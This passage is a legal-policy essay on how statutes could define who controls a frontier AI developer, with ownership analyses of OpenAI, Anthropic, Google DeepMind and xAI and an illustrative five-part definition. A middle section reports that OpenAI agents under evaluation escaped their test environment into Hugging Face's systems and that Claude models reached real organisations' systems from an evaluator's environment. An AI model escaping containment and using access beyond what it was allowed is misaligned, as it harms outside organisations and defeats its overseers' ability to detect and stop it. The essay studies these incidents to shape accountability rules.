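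Amazon and Google fall outside the presumption only because of the word "voting". They own 33.9% and 31.6% of Class N shares, so a threshold of "25% of any class of shares" would make both controllers. Amazon could own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but it has chosen to keep a limit on its ownership. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives that limit as 12%, which presumably measures ownership differently from the 14.7% figure. Class N shares generally gain votes only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can't use them to take over the board.

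Amazon and Google may have influence as suppliers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, notes that they rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell rival AI. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate, slightly less than the amount due. The Federal Reserve's presumptions about large business relationships wouldn't apply, because they start at 5% of the votes and Class N shares have none. A test of practical influence would have to consider whether Anthropic could manage without either supplier, though having two reduces the influence of each.

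The trust's power may be less secure than it appears in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust controls the board only while both groups allow it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Class F will disappear once most of the founders have gone, and that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Control of Anthropic could therefore change even if no one buys shares.

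### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is Google's AI research unit, and Google is wholly owned by Alphabet, a listed company. Alphabet meets the majority and board tests, while Google conducts the training. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have in recent years together held just over half of Alphabet's votes through a class of shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, but each has held well over a quarter of that class, so the 25% presumption would cover each of them.

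xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX earlier in 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Musk held most of SpaceX's votes while it was private, and the table below assumes that he kept them. The merger also reduced the apparent importance of one foreign investor. Nairametrics describes the Saudi company Humain as a significant minority shareholder in xAI after it invested $3 billion in February. A $3 billion stake in SpaceX would have been less than 0.2% of the company at its offer price, far below any threshold in New York's ownership lists.

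### Why the four tests disagree

| Developer | Majority of shares | Most of the board | 25% of a voting class | Conduct of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Nobody | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft and the Foundation on the 2025 figures; perhaps neither now | OpenAI Group |
| Anthropic | Nobody | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust and Founder LLC | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet, whose own board Page and Brin can elect together | Alphabet, and above it Page and Brin | Google |
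| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX, whose own board Musk can elect | SpaceX, and above it Musk | xAI, or SpaceX if the two now operate as one |

At Google DeepMind and xAI, the tests mostly differ in how far up the corporate group they reach. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they identify different bodies, because the founders of both companies wanted money from investors without giving them the final decision. Under a majority test, nobody controls either company, not even the OpenAI Foundation, which could dismiss OpenAI's whole board at any time.

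Whether the OpenAI Foundation meets the 25% presumption also depends on how the company has arranged the Foundation's special voting rights. If these rights belong to a separate class of shares, the Foundation holds all of that class and meets the presumption however small its financial stake becomes. If they come from an agreement or the company's charter, the result depends on the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares. The Foundation has the same power over the directors either way, which is a good reason not to rely on percentages alone.

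The conduct test gives a clear result in all four rows, but it doesn't identify who controls the developer. This doesn't affect California's revenue threshold, since all four developers belong to groups that earn far more than $500 million a year, but it would matter under a rule like the nuclear one, where an authority has to approve a change of control. When enough founders leave Anthropic for Class F to disappear, the authority would have to decide whether control had been transferred, who had given it up and who had gained it.

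Lowering the threshold to avoid missing anyone also causes problems. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI. If it invested the whole amount at the March valuation of $852 billion, it would own about 5.9% of OpenAI as well as 14.7% of Anthropic. Under a rule that treated owning 5% of a company's shares as control, even if the shares carried no votes, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic would be affiliates of Amazon and of each other.

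### When the developer no longer controls the model

Many definitions of control depend on who can change, copy or stop a model now. Suppose L publishes its weights and 50,000 people download them. Each downloader can stop one copy, and L can stop only its own. A test of present control therefore makes the downloaders responsible for their own copies. That is sensible when the question is how somebody used a copy, but it's a poor answer when the question is what dangerous abilities the model acquired in training or which tests L ran before publication, because only L knows.

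The result is even less useful if someone steals the weights. The thief fully controls the new copy but won't apply for a licence or publish a safety report. SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies within the developer's control, so L would have had no such duty for the stolen one. That limit makes sense for shutdown, since L can't switch off a machine it can't find. But if the same limit defined the responsible party in general, the party responsible for the stolen copy would be an unknown criminal, and L, the only company the authority could question, would have no duties for it.

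A model can also act beyond its authority without anybody taking a copy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

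Nobody controlled the agents in the sense of directing what they did. OpenAI could in principle have stopped them on its own machines, but its staff didn't yet know there was anything to stop. On the machines at Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the company able to stop them. A law that assigned responsibility to whoever could halt the activity at that moment might therefore make Hugging Face, the victim, the responsible party.

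Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. By that standard, OpenAI lacked control for at least part of the period from May to July. That finding is useful to an investigator, but the standard would be a bad condition for legal duties, because a company would have fewer duties the less it noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not propose using it that way. They want each consequential decision to have a named owner before anybody acts on it.

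A test based on past conduct avoids these results. L trained the model, and publication or theft does not change that. OpenAI trained the models behind the agents, whatever the agents later did. Some of the agents were in training runs, so the definition should also cover a run that has started but not finished, as California's does.

Past conduct other than training also matters. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems. A test based only on who trained the model would identify Anthropic but not the evaluator, which may have made the mistake. The law needs a way to make a second party responsible without releasing the developer.

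### The objection that developers can't undo the past

The obvious objection to "has trained" is that it makes a company responsible for something it can no longer prevent. L can't recall 50,000 copies, and it is the victim of a theft. The status would also have no natural end, so a laboratory that published a model in 2026 could still be receiving complaints about it in 2040, when its staff have left and everyone else has better models. Some developers would stop publishing weights, which would hurt researchers and small firms that can't afford to train their own models.

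One reply is that L did control the decisions that mattered. It chose whether to publish and how much to spend on security, and it would make those choices differently if it knew its duty would continue after it lost the weights. Suppose better security would cost L $5 million and reduce the chance of a theft from 2% to 1%, and a theft would cause $1 billion in harm to others. The security would reduce the expected harm by 1% × $1 billion = $10 million, so it is worth buying. If L's responsibility ended with the theft, L would compare the $5 million only with its own losses and might not buy it.

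That argument justifies a duty to take care before the loss, but not a duty to do the impossible afterwards. L can still meet most of the duties in question after a theft. It can report the theft, which California requires, and it can describe what the model can do and warn the people most at risk. The responsible party for a model need not pay for every injury that involves it.

The complaint about time is harder to answer. L can keep its training records for years at little cost, but it can't keep testing an old model against every new misuse. A legislature could end the duty to investigate after a fixed period and require L only to preserve records and answer questions after that. For published weights, it could limit L's responsibility to dangers L knew of or could have found by reasonable testing before publication. Some developers would still decide against publishing, which is the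 rule's purpose when testing has revealed a serious danger.

### An illustrative definition in five parts

A drafter can combine these tests so that each covers what another misses. The following rules are one illustration, and another drafter might choose different numbers. They define a controlling party as a developer, anyone who controls a developer, or a holder the authority designates.

1. Training. A developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a run planned to exceed that figure. Further training of somebody else's model also makes a person a developer if the original training passed 10^26 and the further training took more than 3 x 10^25 operations. To train a model is to choose the data and method and order the run to start. A developer keeps this status if it sells, publishes or loses the model.
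2. Votes and directors. Anyone who can appoint most of a developer's directors controls it. The law presumes that anyone with at least 25% of its votes, whether on directors or on general matters, controls it too. Both rules apply again to each company that they have already reached. A holder of votes can rebut the presumption by proving that somebody else chooses most of the directors and that it cannot decide any of the matters listed in the next rule.
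3. Other influence. Anyone else controls a developer if, through a contract, a loan or other means, it can decide whether a training run starts or stops, who receives the weights, or whether the developer releases a model. The power merely to withdraw machines or money does not count.
4. Designation. After a hearing, the authority may name anyone who holds, runs or tests a copy of a model whose training passed 10^26 operations, including a modified copy. It must publish its reasons. The order does not release the developer.
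5. Shared control. The developer applies for any licence and files the reports. Its application must list everyone who controls it, and they must pass the authority's checks and obey its orders. A designated holder is responsible for its own copy and its own tests. If several developers trained a model together, each has all the duties until they file an agreement that names one of them.

The developer's application could also name an employee with the power to stop a run. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", so the licensing authority should see evidence of a test.

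The tracing test gives these results.

| Term | What it leads to | Where the path stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, and a number of operations | Technical records; for an unfinished run, the written plan or the chip rental |
| To train | Choice of data and method; the order to start | Instructions, contracts and logs |
| Control through votes or directors | A developer, or a company already reached from one | Share registers and company charters |
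| Control through other influence | Power to decide one of three matters | Agreements, minutes and messages; in doubtful cases, a judge's view of "can decide" |
| Designated holder | An order about a copy of a model | The published order |
| Authority | The office that the Act names | The Act |

The rule on votes and directors applies recursively, but only upwards from a developer. This closes the gap that companies owning each other could otherwise leave. The other defined terms are not circular.

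### Running the definition on the example

| Party | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L | Developer | It trained a model with 1.2 x 10^26 operations |
| C | Not covered unless the authority designates it | It rented out chips and can only withdraw them |
| I | Presumed to control L | It has 30% of the votes |
| N | Controls L | It appoints five of the nine directors |
| F | Not covered unless the authority designates it | Its further training took only 2 x 10^25 operations |

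L would apply for the licence and list both N and investor I. The investor has a good chance of rebutting the presumption, because N chooses most of the directors, but it would fail if its investment agreement let it block a model's release. If C's engineers chose the training method while L chose the data and ordered the start, neither company would meet the whole description of training. The drafter should add that people who divide these choices train the model jointly.

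F's case shows why designation is useful. If F removed the safeguards from its own copy, it would stay far below the compute threshold, but the authority could designate F as the holder of that version. The authority could also designate C if it needed someone to shut down a copy on C's machines. L would remain responsible for the original training in both cases.

At OpenAI, the definition covers OpenAI Group and the Foundation. It also covers Microsoft if Microsoft still has 25% of the votes, though Microsoft could point out that the Foundation appoints the whole board. At Anthropic, it covers the trust and presumes that Founder LLC has control. It would not cover any individual, because each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, or 14.3%, and the trust is meant to have five trustees, each with 20% if their votes are equal. If three founders left while Class F still existed,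 the remaining four would each have exactly 25%, and the presumption would cover them all.

### Where the definition is still weak

As under the banking rule, people can stay just below the numerical thresholds, for example by stopping further training at 2.9 x 10^25 operations. The rule on other influence and the power to designate reduce this problem, but both take longer to apply than a numerical threshold. Distillation leaves a bigger gap, because the authority couldn't even designate the people who use a student model if the model's own training took fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress could expressly let the authority revise the threshold, but developers would then have to check more often whether the law covered them.

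The voting presumption can also be too broad. Suppose one company holds 25% of L, a second holds 25% of the first, and a third holds 25% of the second. The third company's financial interest in L is 25% x 25% x 25%, or about 1.6%, yet the presumption covers it. It can rebut the presumption, but it must pay lawyers to prove that it has no power. Requiring a majority of the votes above the first level would exclude the third company, but it would also exclude a dominant shareholder with 40% of a holding company.

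Judges would still have to determine when someone "can decide" whether a model is released. A supplier that threatens to withdraw its chips unless L delays a model is using a power that is excluded, withdrawing chips, to gain control over release, which is included. I think most courts would look at whether L gave way, but L's directors might say they changed their minds for other reasons.

The definition depends on an authority that can find people and make them obey. Under it, Alibaba would count as the developer of a Qwen model above the threshold, but could ignore the authority's order from China. The authority could not find an anonymous holder of published weights.

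A developer can also dissolve. If L sold its model to another company and then dissolved, the authority could designate the buyer, which would hold a copy. If L had published the weights first, there might be no buyer, and N and I would no longer control a developer. A drafter could close this gap by putting the rule on votes and directors in the past tense as well, to cover whoever controlled L when L trained the model. An investor that sold its shares years before an accident would then have to answer the authority's questions about L, possibly without any of L's records.
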